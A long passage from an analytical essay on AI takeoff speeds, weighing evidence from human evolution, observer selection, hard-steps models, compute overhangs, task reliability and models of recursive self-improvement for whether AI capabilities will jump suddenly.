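- **Developers may train for the wrong thing.** They may be unable to specify the abilities they want, so they train on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that broader abilities follow. Natural selection produced human intelligence in a similarly indirect way.

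These are plausible ways for an overhang to build up, but Ngo's second question sets too strict a test. Christiano's argument requires only that developers find most of the important simple improvements before a very large overhang accumulates. Ngo also points out a reason to expect smoother progress in AI than in evolution. An animal needs a full set of abilities to survive, while an AI can be valuable with large gaps because people can do the parts of a job that it can't.

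### Whether culture did the work

Ngo's distinction between general and cultural skills is also the basis of the cultural intelligence hypothesis. According to this idea, people evolved special abilities to learn from others, and most of the other mental differences between adult humans and apes come from what people learn. The rival view, the general intelligence hypothesis, is that larger brains made people better at all kinds of thinking.

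In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared these hypotheses by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children. The children were two and a half years old, so they could talk but had not been to school. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing a suitable tool. Six were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze. If people simply have more general intelligence than other apes, the children should have done better than the apes on both kinds of task.

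| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks | about 74% | 33–36% | 33–36% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well overall on the physical tasks. Chimpanzees were better at adding quantities and using a stick to fetch a reward, while children were better at working out causes before they acted. The children did much better than the chimpanzees on the social tasks, as the cultural hypothesis predicts.

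The comparison may have been unfair to the apes. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* lists representative studies that found children ahead of apes, and says that all of them tested the apes in cages but not the children. The groups also differed in age, in preparation and in how researchers chose them. In the study by Herrmann and colleagues, a parent accompanied each child, and the chimpanzees averaged ten years old. A human gave all the tests, which could have put the apes at a particular disadvantage in social tasks because they had to deal with a member of another species.

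The equal scores on physical tasks are also hard to interpret. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons took the same tests and got results largely comparable to those of the apes. Macaques have far smaller brains than chimpanzees, so a test that barely distinguishes them may also miss important differences in general intelligence between chimpanzees and children. A child's brain is also still developing at two and a half, so some human advantages may appear later for biological reasons.

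Tool use gives the hypothesis some further support. *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes' tool-use behaviours* reports that children can invent, without being taught, the kinds of tool use seen in wild apes. It attributes the much greater variety of human tools to design improvements accumulated over generations.

The timing of human achievements is stronger evidence. People lived for roughly 290,000 years with brains of about modern size before anyone farmed, and another 11,000 years or more passed before modern science. Accumulated knowledge and a much larger population to add to it can explain why technology then advanced so much in a few centuries, which biological changes can't easily explain.

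Human culture had precursors, though. Apes have local traditions of tool use that they partly learn from one another, and *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* discusses the complaint that researchers demand stricter proof of culture in apes than in people. If ape traditions count as culture, the main change in humans was that they could preserve knowledge and build on it more reliably.

Culture also doesn't rule out an important improvement in individual brains. Yudkowsky argues that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly between brains, they would probably never understand linear algebra. He also notes that the mathematician John von Neumann did far more scientific work than an average person, though his brain was less than twice the average size. Von Neumann and the average person both had access to human culture, so culture alone can't explain the difference.

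Culture and individual intelligence may well have increased together. As useful knowledge accumulates, good learners gain a greater advantage, and better learners can accumulate more knowledge. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* treats this feedback and competition to outwit rivals as the two main explanations for the rapid growth of the human brain. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) gives some evidence for the cultural explanation. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean orangutans and have more chances to learn from one another. When the researchers tested both species in zoos, under similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems by themselves.

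### AI that begins with human culture

Chimpanzees were poor cultural learners, so they accumulated little knowledge, and with little knowledge to learn from, better cultural learning brought them little benefit. AI systems trained on human writing don't face this obstacle, because they have a vast stock of knowledge available from the beginning and their training rewards them for using it.

The different explanations of the human case therefore lead to different predictions:

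| Explanation of the human case | Prediction for AI trained on human culture |
|---|---|
| General intelligence has a threshold | AI stays broad but shallow until a system crosses the threshold, then its abilities jump |
| Natural selection neglected useful abilities | AI becomes steadily more useful, because developers exploit each improvement early |
| Human brains crossed a threshold for accumulating culture | AI approaches human level without repeating the human leap, because it already has the culture |

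Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden leap in AI abilities during training. A person learns a great deal in a lifetime, but genes pass on almost none of it. Culture gave people a much faster way to preserve what they learned. AI training already stores what a system learns in the network, which developers can copy as often as they like. AI therefore has no equally large bottleneck of this kind left to remove.

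Unlike chimpanzees, the AI systems of 2026 can already do advanced mathematics and programming, though they still have gaps in their abilities. This fits the predictions of steady progress better than the idea that AI would be nearly useless until it became fully general. It doesn't rule out a later threshold, and systems that have absorbed human knowledge might still suddenly become much better at using it.

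A jump could also come when AI systems begin to build extensively on one another's discoveries. They could share knowledge far more completely than people, who have to explain or demonstrate a skill. Yudkowsky suggests that humanity may have barely crossed the threshold for accumulating knowledge, and imagines thousands of copies of Einstein passing complete thoughts to one another. He also considers the possibility that going from no accumulation to a little brought most of the benefit, and that perfect sharing would add much less. We can't tell from human evolution which is right, because it includes no species that went far beyond human level.

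## How much can be learned from a single example?

As far as anyone knows, human-level intelligence has evolved only once on Earth. The eight billion people alive today are not separate cases, because they all inherited much the same brain from the same ancestors. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky says that someone who had seen intelligence arise on a few other planets could tell where along the smooth trend lines the sudden changes come, but "we haven't watched it happen on other planets".

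### What one case does to an estimate

A forecaster can treat an opinion about a rate as if it came from cases already seen. Someone who thinks jumps are 10% likely might hold that view as firmly as if they had seen one jump in 10 cases, or as firmly as if they had seen 10 jumps in 100. Statisticians call this a beta prior. If it carries the weight of n cases, a of which were jumps, the estimate is a/n. After one more case, which turns out to be a jump, the estimate becomes

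(a + 1) / (n + 1).

| Weight of the prior | Estimate at the start | After one observed jump | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cases | 10% | 40% | 55% |
| 10 cases | 10% | 18% | 25% |
| 100 cases | 10% | 11% | 12% |

So people who agree that jumps are 10% likely, and agree that the rise of humans was one, can still end up far apart.

Davidson used the same kind of prior to estimate when AGI will arrive in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to that report from the research group Epoch AI, shows what goes wrong when a prior has too little weight. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the probability of events nobody has yet seen, starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. By that rule, the people at the 1956 conference that founded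 AI research should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and 91% within ten.

A forecaster could weigh the human example against the history of technology. Sempere's rough figure was 4 large, robust jumps in 50 technologies, or 8%. Counting the rise of humans as another jump, in a fifty-first case, raises this to just under 10%. But a forecaster might think that the 50 technologies are only as informative about intelligence as five closer cases would be. Adding the human case would then raise the estimate from 8% to 23%.

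A single case can settle a question if there is good reason to think that all other cases are like it. One careful measurement of gold's melting point is enough, because all pure gold melts at the same temperature under the same pressure. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that all routes to intelligence are alike.

Even the modest increases in the table depend on the assumption that evolution and engineering are draws from the same process. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* disputes this assumption, arguing that the human leap had causes specific to evolution. Suppose there is an even chance that the two share a process, and that the human jump was equally likely whether or not they do. With a prior worth 10 cases, the estimate for AI is then 14%, halfway between 18% if they share a process and 10% if they don't.

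The estimate for AI is lower still if, as Christiano argues, the human jump happened for reasons specific to evolution. Suppose the jump was 50% likely if evolution works differently from engineering, but only 10% likely if they share a process. The jump is then evidence that they differ. The chance that they share a process falls from 50% to 17%, and the estimate for AI is about 11%.

### Every observer lives where intelligence arose

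Some writers argue that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do it fairly soon. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out a flaw in this argument by describing two possibilities. In one, there is a smooth path from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does.

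In both cases, everyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. So we can't tell which possibility is true just from the fact that humans evolved. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

Any observers would find in their own past every step that intelligence required, however improbable those steps were. This weakens any claim that intelligence must evolve easily because it evolved here. It also weakens the same claim about every earlier step, such as the first cells and the first neurons.

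The observer selection effect mostly doesn't bias the evidence about how abruptly intelligence changed the world. If intelligence took a hundred million years to bring great power on one planet and ten thousand years on another, both planets would have observers who could ask how abrupt the change was. The abruptness of the human record is therefore still evidence, though from only one case.

There is a partial exception, because planets stay habitable for a limited time. Hanson illustrates this with a person who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, when the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. If people hear only about attempts that opened all five, the three hardest locks all seem to take roughly the same time, about 0.2 to 0.3 hours each, and so would a lock that normally takes a million years. Similarly, a very improbable step in evolution can look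 quick to the observers it produced, so the short interval between apes and humans doesn't prove that the step was easy. But this bias affects how long the step seems to have taken, and has little to do with how much power people gained afterwards.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for observer selection. On one view, the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers. Since all observers live where intelligence arose, finding oneself on such a planet is no evidence of how easily intelligence arises. Another view adds the self-indication assumption, that people should also favour theories on which more observers exist. On this view, if a coin toss creates 10 people on heads and 1,000 on tails, anyone created should think tails 100 times as likely as heads. By the same reasoning, the theory that intelligence arises easily becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰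 times as likely as the theory that it is hard to produce, which could overwhelm almost any opposing evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation.

### Whether humans needed rare luck

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that human evolution probably required rare luck. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the Earth may remain habitable for only about another billion. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than this, people should expect to find themselves on a younger planet. If it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, the rare successes would tend to come late, as humans did. Carter concluded that the path to humans included at least one "hard step", which would normally take longer than the time available.

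The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. If there were seven steps and the Earth's habitable period is 5.6 billion years, only (4.5/5.6)⁷, or a little over a fifth, of the planets that complete them all would do so as early as the Earth did. With more steps, the fraction would be even smaller. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there were probably fewer than eight, and at most one since the human line split from that of chimpanzees. Hard steps should be scattered across billions of years, so if the last of seven fell within the past 6 million years, the chance that another did too is under 1%.

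This makes it unlikely that a long run of lucky breakthroughs turned apes into humans. A single lucky breakthrough remains possible, and would fit the view that AI lacks some crucial ingredient. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that any of a dozen factors might be the "missing piece" that sets one AI far ahead of the rest, as humans pulled away from other animals. But how improbable an innovation is doesn't determine how suddenly it takes effect.

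Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) challenge Carter's model in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, published in *Science Advances* in February 2025. They propose that there may have been no hard steps. On their account, humans came late because the Earth's surface became suitable for them late, and they evolved fairly soon afterwards. An innovation that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out, or the first species to succeed may have left no room for others. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted Carter.

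Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, that Mills and colleagues' account does not explain a coincidence. The great transitions in life's history are spaced fairly evenly, and the typical gap is about as long as the time the Earth has left. By Mills and colleagues' own figures, the five most popular candidates for hard steps average about 0.84 billion years apart. Carter's model predicts this pattern.

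Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, instead propose two especially hard thresholds, the genetic code and symbolic language. In both, the code is useless without an interpreter and the interpreter depends on the code, so evolution had to produce a working pair. They offer this as a conjecture about why advanced societies might be rare.

These disputes matter more for how often intelligence evolves than for how suddenly AI might improve. If Mills and colleagues are right, human intelligence was less of a fluke, but it is still only one example. If Prokopenko and colleagues are right, language may have been a rare and very powerful step, but AI systems trained on human writing start with it.

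### The example stops at human level

Human evolution runs from apes to humans, so it ends where takeoff would begin.

Three curves of intelligence could be identical from the earliest apes to modern people and then diverge above human level, where one flattens out, one keeps rising at the same rate and one shoots upwards. Every fossil and stone tool fits all three, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

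People have had brains of about the modern size for roughly 300,000 years. AI Impacts notes that humans show it is possible to reach human-level intelligence without immediately going far beyond it, but that this is usually explained by a limit on hardware. Larger brains use more energy, and greater intelligence can mean a longer childhood. Natural selection stops favouring more intelligence once these disadvantages outweigh the benefits to survival and reproduction, even if much greater intelligence is possible. AI developers face different constraints and can buy more chips, so human level may not be a natural stopping point for AI.

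There may be another selection effect. People began to ask what lies beyond human intelligence within a few centuries of inventing modern science, which left almost no time for their brains to evolve further. Any other species would probably ask soon after it became able to, and would find that its intelligence had evolved little beyond that point. That human intelligence has evolved no further is therefore poor evidence of a ceiling.

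No one has yet redesigned a human brain. People have made themselves far more capable through schooling, writing and computers, but each generation still starts with much the same brain. Alexander imagines Elon Musk replacing his brain with an equally capable computer that he can edit, then taking a year to find an improvement that raises his IQ by one point. The next improvement might take longer, because he has already found the easiest one, or less time, because he is now slightly cleverer. Since no one has tried this, human history doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

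### From average to exceptional

Differences among people give some direct evidence about the human range. AI Impacts notes that brain size correlates with intelligence among people, and that differences in intelligence seem to go with large differences in some important abilities, such as devising new theories in physics. Alexander imagines a world in which only people with an IQ of 100 had ever done mathematics. He thinks that if Terence Tao, one of the best living mathematicians, then appeared, Tao could advance the subject by centuries in a very short time.

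If these differences in ability come from small differences between brains, they are evidence that a gradual improvement can have abrupt effects. But mathematics and physics probably exaggerate the effect. A proof with one fatal gap may be worth little, and whoever finishes first gets most of the credit. In many other jobs, the best person does perhaps two or three times as much as an average one. Historians also pick out exceptional people for their achievements, which reflect differences in training, effort and opportunity as well as differences between brains.

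IQ can't extend the comparison beyond human level because it ranks people against one another. On the usual scale, the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. If scores followed the bell curve exactly, about one person in 76 billion would reach 200, and 76 billion is more than nine times the number of people alive. Alexander gives Tao a score of 200 only for the sake of argument. An "IQ of 800" for an AI would have no defined meaning.

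Average and exceptional people are also not independent examples, because they have the same kind of brain and draw on the same accumulated knowledge. Comparing them shows how much ability varies within one design, but only up to the level of the best human.

### Possible second examples

A second example would be most useful if it were independent of human evolution and reached human level or beyond. None of the main candidates fully meets both conditions.

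| Candidate | Independent of human evolution? | Reaches human level or beyond? |
|---|---|---|
| Crows and octopuses | Largely, though they share very early ancestors with humans | No |
| Neanderthals and other extinct relatives | No | Possibly human level |
| Isolated human societies | In culture, but not in biology | Human level only |
| AI systems | Partly, since people design them and train them on human work | Beyond it in some kinds of work |

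The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The line leading to crows split from the human line about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

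Crows and octopuses are not human ancestors, so human observers could have existed without them. The observer selection effect therefore largely doesn't apply to their intelligence, which Shulman and Bostrom take as good evidence that evolution can get from simple nervous systems to fairly complex minds without extraordinary luck. But these cases aren't fully independent. All these animals inherited nerve cells, which evolved only once, and they may share some less visible feature that made intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins already present in a common ancestor.

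Neither crows nor octopuses reached human-level intelligence, and it isn't clear that their kind of intelligence could. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, whose methods beat people at chess but can't easily be adapted to other tasks. The absence of a second human-level species is not strong evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve, because humans may have filled the niche it would have occupied. Animal intelligence could therefore fit either a threshold that only humans crossed or a gradual path on which no other species faced enough selection pressure to continue.

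Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our extinct relatives, such as the Neanderthals. But these relatives inherited large brains from an ancestor they shared with modern humans, so even if their intelligence did evolve separately, it would be only a partial repeat of the last part of the same evolutionary history.

Isolated societies come closer to a repeated experiment on culture. People in the Americas had almost no contact with the rest of the world for more than 10,000 years. They independently developed farming, cities and writing, although writing appeared there at least 2,000 years later than in Mesopotamia. This suggests that the growth of human power after the last ice age was not a single lucky accident. But people in the Americas and elsewhere had the same kind of brain, so comparing them doesn't reveal what a better brain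 would do. Neither population had modern science when they met in 1492, so the most recent acceleration has no independent second case.

AI systems are the only candidate examples that go beyond human level, and they have surpassed the best people at chess, Go and parts of mathematics. They also come from the process that forecasters want to predict, so using them as evidence doesn't require assuming that evolution and engineering work alike. But they are not independent of human intelligence, or very independent of one another, since most leading systems use similar methods, chips and training data. Ten models that improve smoothly therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent cases would.

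AI Impacts discusses the claim that AlphaZero, a program that mastered several board games by playing against itself, was a jump in the ability to play different games with one system. The group had not checked the claim, but argued that even if it was true, one jump among so many lines of AI research might not make another much more likely, and would not show where to expect one. A jump would be stronger evidence if it came in a measure that researchers had already been working hard to improve.

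## What else could make AI jump near human level?

AI could jump near human level even without improving itself. Developers might find one missing idea, or run a new method on the huge amount of computing power they already own. They could also deploy millions of copies of the first capable system, or make AI just reliable enough to finish long jobs that it used to fail partway through.

### A missing ingredient

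If general intelligence depends on a simple idea that nobody has found yet, finding it could turn limited systems into general ones in a single step. AI Impacts gives some reasons to think intelligence might be this simple. For example, evolution produced it fairly quickly, and the thinking needed to play Go might be most of what many other intellectual tasks require. But the group finds the argument weak, because people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare.

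In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a more detailed case, based on the brain. He thinks large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will never be able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue on their own. People can do this, with a brain whose design fits in a fairly small genome. Byrnes believes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs more or less the same learning algorithm across its roughly 100 million similar units. Neuroscientists haven't worked out what that algorithm is, so he concludes that AI developers are missing at least one powerful way of learning.

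Byrnes guesses that once a brain-like system did anything impressive, developers would need at most about 30 person-years of work to make it superintelligent. Language models learn mostly by imitating human writing, which makes them useful early but, he argues, makes it hard for them to go beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with board games. Most of the difficulty would come before it reached human level, and it could then keep improving with little extra work.

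The brain proves that people can learn in this way, but the first artificial versions might still learn slowly or make poor use of computer chips. Byrnes replies that gradualists need to identify something that would hold developers back for years after the method starts to look impressive, and he can't think of anything.

Another objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable idea. Byrnes concedes that such breakthroughs are rare, but notes that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases. He also compares the search to the Riemann hypothesis, which had long gone unproved despite a million-dollar prize. AI might help find a missing ingredient, but Byrnes expects language models to help no more than ordinary research software does.

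Other researchers think that current methods lack something important. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), estimates in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. His main complaint is that they stop learning after training.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also considers learning on the job the main missing ability, but he doesn't expect a jump when it arrives. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. Developers could train an AI to do this for one laboratory, but the next laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a human assistant would adapt without new training. Patel compares this ability to learning from examples in a prompt, which GPT-3 could do in 2020 and which developers are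 still improving. He expects learning on the job to take another five to ten years to reach human level, and he expects rival companies to copy each advance quickly.

### One big idea or many small ones

The record only partly supports the common gradualist claim that AI has improved through many small changes. One estimate is that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various innovations and could account for a factor of 3,360. Two changes together multiplied efficiency by about 1,300. One was the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and the other was a better rule for dividing computing power between larger models and more training data.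 All the other innovations they counted together multiplied efficiency by only 2.6.

Although one idea, the Transformer, produced most of the gain, its benefit arrived gradually because it grows with scale, and developers increased their computing budgets over several years. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the older design in some of the smaller experiments and 29 times as efficient in larger ones. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023 gives an advantage of about 350 times. These figures are uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

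After the Transformer, smaller improvements seem to have mattered more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published designs and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold. But in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes suggests that the modest gains in design show that researchers quickly get close to the best a new method can do, so the next method could also mature quickly. He does not consider this strong evidence.

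### What reasoning models suggest

The closest recent example of a missing ingredient is the reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests about as much as they would have with ten times the initial training, though the extra training probably took less than 20% more computing power. In Anthropic's models, about half the gain came from letting the model think for longer, which costs money with each use.

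If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, this gain equaled about one year of progress. It was also uneven. OpenAI found little improvement in personal writing, and about a tenth of the tests that Epoch AI examined showed essentially none.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that on three of four measures, reasoning models brought a one-off gain, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. Those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so correct ones can be rewarded during training. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration.

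Reasoning models are some evidence that one new method can cause a small jump and then faster progress, at least in some kinds of work. The ingredient Byrnes imagines would have a much broader effect, because a system with it would improve at once in many jobs that nobody had trained it for, without using more computing power.

### Computing power waiting for a method

A new idea has a larger immediate effect if developers already have far more computing power than it needs. If nobody had invented the Transformer until 2023, developers could have gained its 350-fold advantage all at once instead of over several years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training budgets of notable models grow 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 350-fold gain equals about four years of growth.

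Byrnes expects a much larger overhang. He guesses that developers could train a brain-like system to human level on a single graphics card made for video games, using less than a thousandth of the computing power that went into language models in 2022. A thousandfold surplus would equal about five years of growth in the computing power used for training. A ten-year jump would require a surplus of more than a millionfold.

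AI Impacts objects that, if more hardware brings large benefits, developers will already be using a great deal of it by the time AI approaches human level. This is a good objection to an overhang for current methods, but it is weaker for a new method, because every chip that companies buy for language models could also run whatever replaces them. The hardware argument therefore depends on someone finding an idea that makes much better use of the chips.

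A new method may also be hard to scale up. Patel and Han note that larger training runs tend to break, because calculations become unstable or memory runs out. Much research on model design has gone into solving these problems. If a new method ran into similar problems, developers would need time to solve them before they could use all their computing power on it.

Reasoning models had a small overhang of this kind. Their special training used little computing power at first, so companies could expand it quickly with chips they already had. But the easy gains may not last. Patel cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that this training would need about a million times as much computing power to produce a gain similar to the one from one GPT generation to the next.

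Small experiments could give some warning of an overhang if they show a method's lead over the standard one widening as both get more computing power. But a method can look unimpressive in small tests and become valuable only at a scale few people can afford to try.

### Millions of copies

Developers can copy an AI system almost for free, and training one takes far more computing power than running it. Suppose a company trains a model on 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, over 100 days. Each token takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter in training and about two when the model is running. The same chips could therefore run the trained model on about 300 billion tokens a day. If one copy used 100,000 tokens for a day's work, the company could run 3 million copies. In practice it would manage fewer, because chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, and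 hard problems can take many more tokens.

AI Impacts replies that most products cost much more to develop than to reproduce, and that software is easy to copy. A new audio player can reach millions of computers quickly, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. If a company already ran 3 million copies of an AI system 95% as productive as the new one, replacing them all would increase output by only about 5%. Copying can make an existing jump larger, but AI Impacts doesn't see how it could start one.

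This reply works if the older system was almost as useful as the new one. If the older system nearly always failed to finish the job, 3 million copies were worth very little, and a modest improvement could suddenly make them valuable. Customers would then want far more copies, so demand for computing power would surge soon after the release.

AI copies could also combine what they learn on the job, which human workers can't do directly. Patel thinks the benefits would diminish as more copies were added, because each of the first thousand AI consultants might learn a lot, but the millionth would probably learn little that the others hadn't.

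### A hundred steps in a row

An ability can exist for years before it is reliable enough to use alone. Willison (2024) quotes the example of a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time. Unreliability matters more when a job has many steps. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, and a single failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing is pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
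|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Raising AI's reliability from 90% to 99% per step makes it almost 14,000 times as likely to finish a 100-step job. Suppose the error rate starts at 10% per step and halves every year. The chance of finishing is 0.6% after one year, 8% after two, 28% after three and 53% after four. An employer who wants AI to succeed at least half the time would not use it for this job until four years had passed. Someone who tracked the error rate could have predicted the change, much as Fermi's team predicted when its nuclear reactor would become critical.

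Work as a whole would change more smoothly, because jobs have different lengths. If AI gets each step right 90% of the time, it has an even chance of completing about 7 steps in a row. At 99% it has an even chance of completing 69, and at 99.9%, 693. AI would therefore take over short jobs first and longer ones later.

The formula also assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. If an AI that gets 90% of steps right learned to catch and fix nine out of ten of its errors, only 1% of its steps would go wrong, and its chance of finishing 100 steps would rise from 0.003% to 37%. A sudden improvement in checking could therefore cause a jump in how much work AI can finish. But people can check AI's work long before AI can do so itself, which makes unreliable systems useful earlier.

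AI Impacts gives an economic reason to doubt that such thresholds cause jumps in value. If a gun became a hundred times as useful once its bullets flew faster than 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The first such guns would therefore be much better but also much more expensive. AI developers could similarly pay for reliability by running each step several times and comparing the answers. This wouldn't help if the system made the same mistake every time.

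Researchers can test whether unreliable steps explain why AI fails at long jobs. If AI finishes 90% of 10-step jobs, the formula predicts that it will finish about 35% of similar 100-step jobs. A much lower figure would suggest that long jobs require another ability, perhaps the one Byrnes thinks is missing. A higher figure would suggest that the AI corrects many of its own mistakes.

### Better at most things, worse at one

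AI must match people at every part of a job before it can replace them completely, and by then it will probably exceed them at most parts. In AI Impacts' example, by the time driverless cars are safe in all conditions, they might be much better than people at noticing bicycles. Cycling could suddenly become safer when these cars become common.

The size of this kind of jump depends on how much work people still do just before AI replaces them. Suppose AI works 100 times as fast as a person but can't do the last 10% of a job. If a person does that part, the job gets done about 9 times as fast as it would without AI. Once AI learns to do that part too, the job gets done 100 times as fast, an elevenfold increase. If AI had first learned all but the last 1%, the job would already have been about 50 times as fast, and the final step would only have doubled the speed.

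AI Impacts points out that people usually start using a new technology before it can replace them. Drivers already navigate by computer, for example, so driverless cars won't bring a jump in navigation. But people can't use all of a machine's strengths this way. A computer's quick reactions don't help much if a person still has to steer. AI Impacts also notes that new technologies often replace old ones, yet large jumps are rare.

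People also vary in skill, so AI will overtake some workers before others, which should spread out its effects, though perhaps not evenly. Patel argues that the best people produce a disproportionate share of the value in office work and research, while copies of an AI model are all about equally good. If so, AI might have less effect than people expect when it matches an average worker, but an explosive effect could follow once it matches the best.

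## Would AI that improves AI cause a jump?

AI research differs from other jobs that AI could take over because it produces better AI. If AI improves the methods used to build AI, each gain helps to make the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. Many people who expect a jump think this feedback will cause it, and they call the result an intelligence explosion.

### Mediocre before great

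Yudkowsky compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which sustains itself once each fission causes, on average, at least one more. If each AI improvement leads on average to less than one further improvement, AI adds only a limited amount to what human researchers achieve. If it leads to more than one, improvements multiply without human help. Adding a single layer of graphite and uranium made the reaction in Fermi's pile self-sustaining, and on this view one modest advance might do the same for AI improvement.

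Christiano answers that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. One system might speed up research by 10%, the next by 30% and the one after that by 100%. People would see progress begin to accelerate before the acceleration became extreme.

Alexander objects that AI has no equivalent of neutron loss. Neutrons escape from a small nuclear pile, but developers keep software improvements and build on them, so even weak self-improvement should add to progress from the start.

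Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, which leaves the harder ones for later. Self-improvement therefore speeds up only if AI gets better at research faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

### How long each doubling takes

Eth and Davidson (2025) present a simple model of this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They assume that AI does all the research and that the supply of chips stays fixed, so all progress comes from software. Software includes network designs, training methods, data and the tools around an AI model. Its quality doubles when the improvement is as useful as being able to run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

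The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The length of each doubling follows in three steps:

1. For software to double, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.
2. After each doubling, AI does research twice as fast.
3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

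If the first doubling takes six months, the results are:

| r | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | About 510 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2, 3.8 | A little over 3 years |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | Just under 20 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as good. When r is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. If the first takes six months, all the doublings together take no more than 6 / (1 − 0.71), or about 20 months. Taken literally, the model predicts infinitely good software by then. Real software would reach some limit first, because any set of chips has a best possible program. Eth and Davidson suspect that this limit is far above the first AI able to do all AI research.

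The model supports Alexander's objection. When r is 0.5, software improves by the same amount every six months. That growth is slow in percentage terms, but it doesn't die out as a nuclear chain reaction does when k is below 1.

Crossing r = 1 also has a much smaller immediate effect than crossing k = 1. Ten doublings take about 87 months when r is 0.9 and 46 months when it is 1.1. A far smaller difference in k has a much larger effect because a chain reaction runs through thousands of generations, while software would go through a few dozen doublings at most.

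### A smooth curve that looks like a jump

Even when r is above 1, the curve has no break. If r is 2 and software takes six months to become twice as good, it is 5.8 times as good after 12 months, 68 times after 18 and about 1,800 times after 20. Someone who knew r and the length of the first doubling could have predicted all of these figures.

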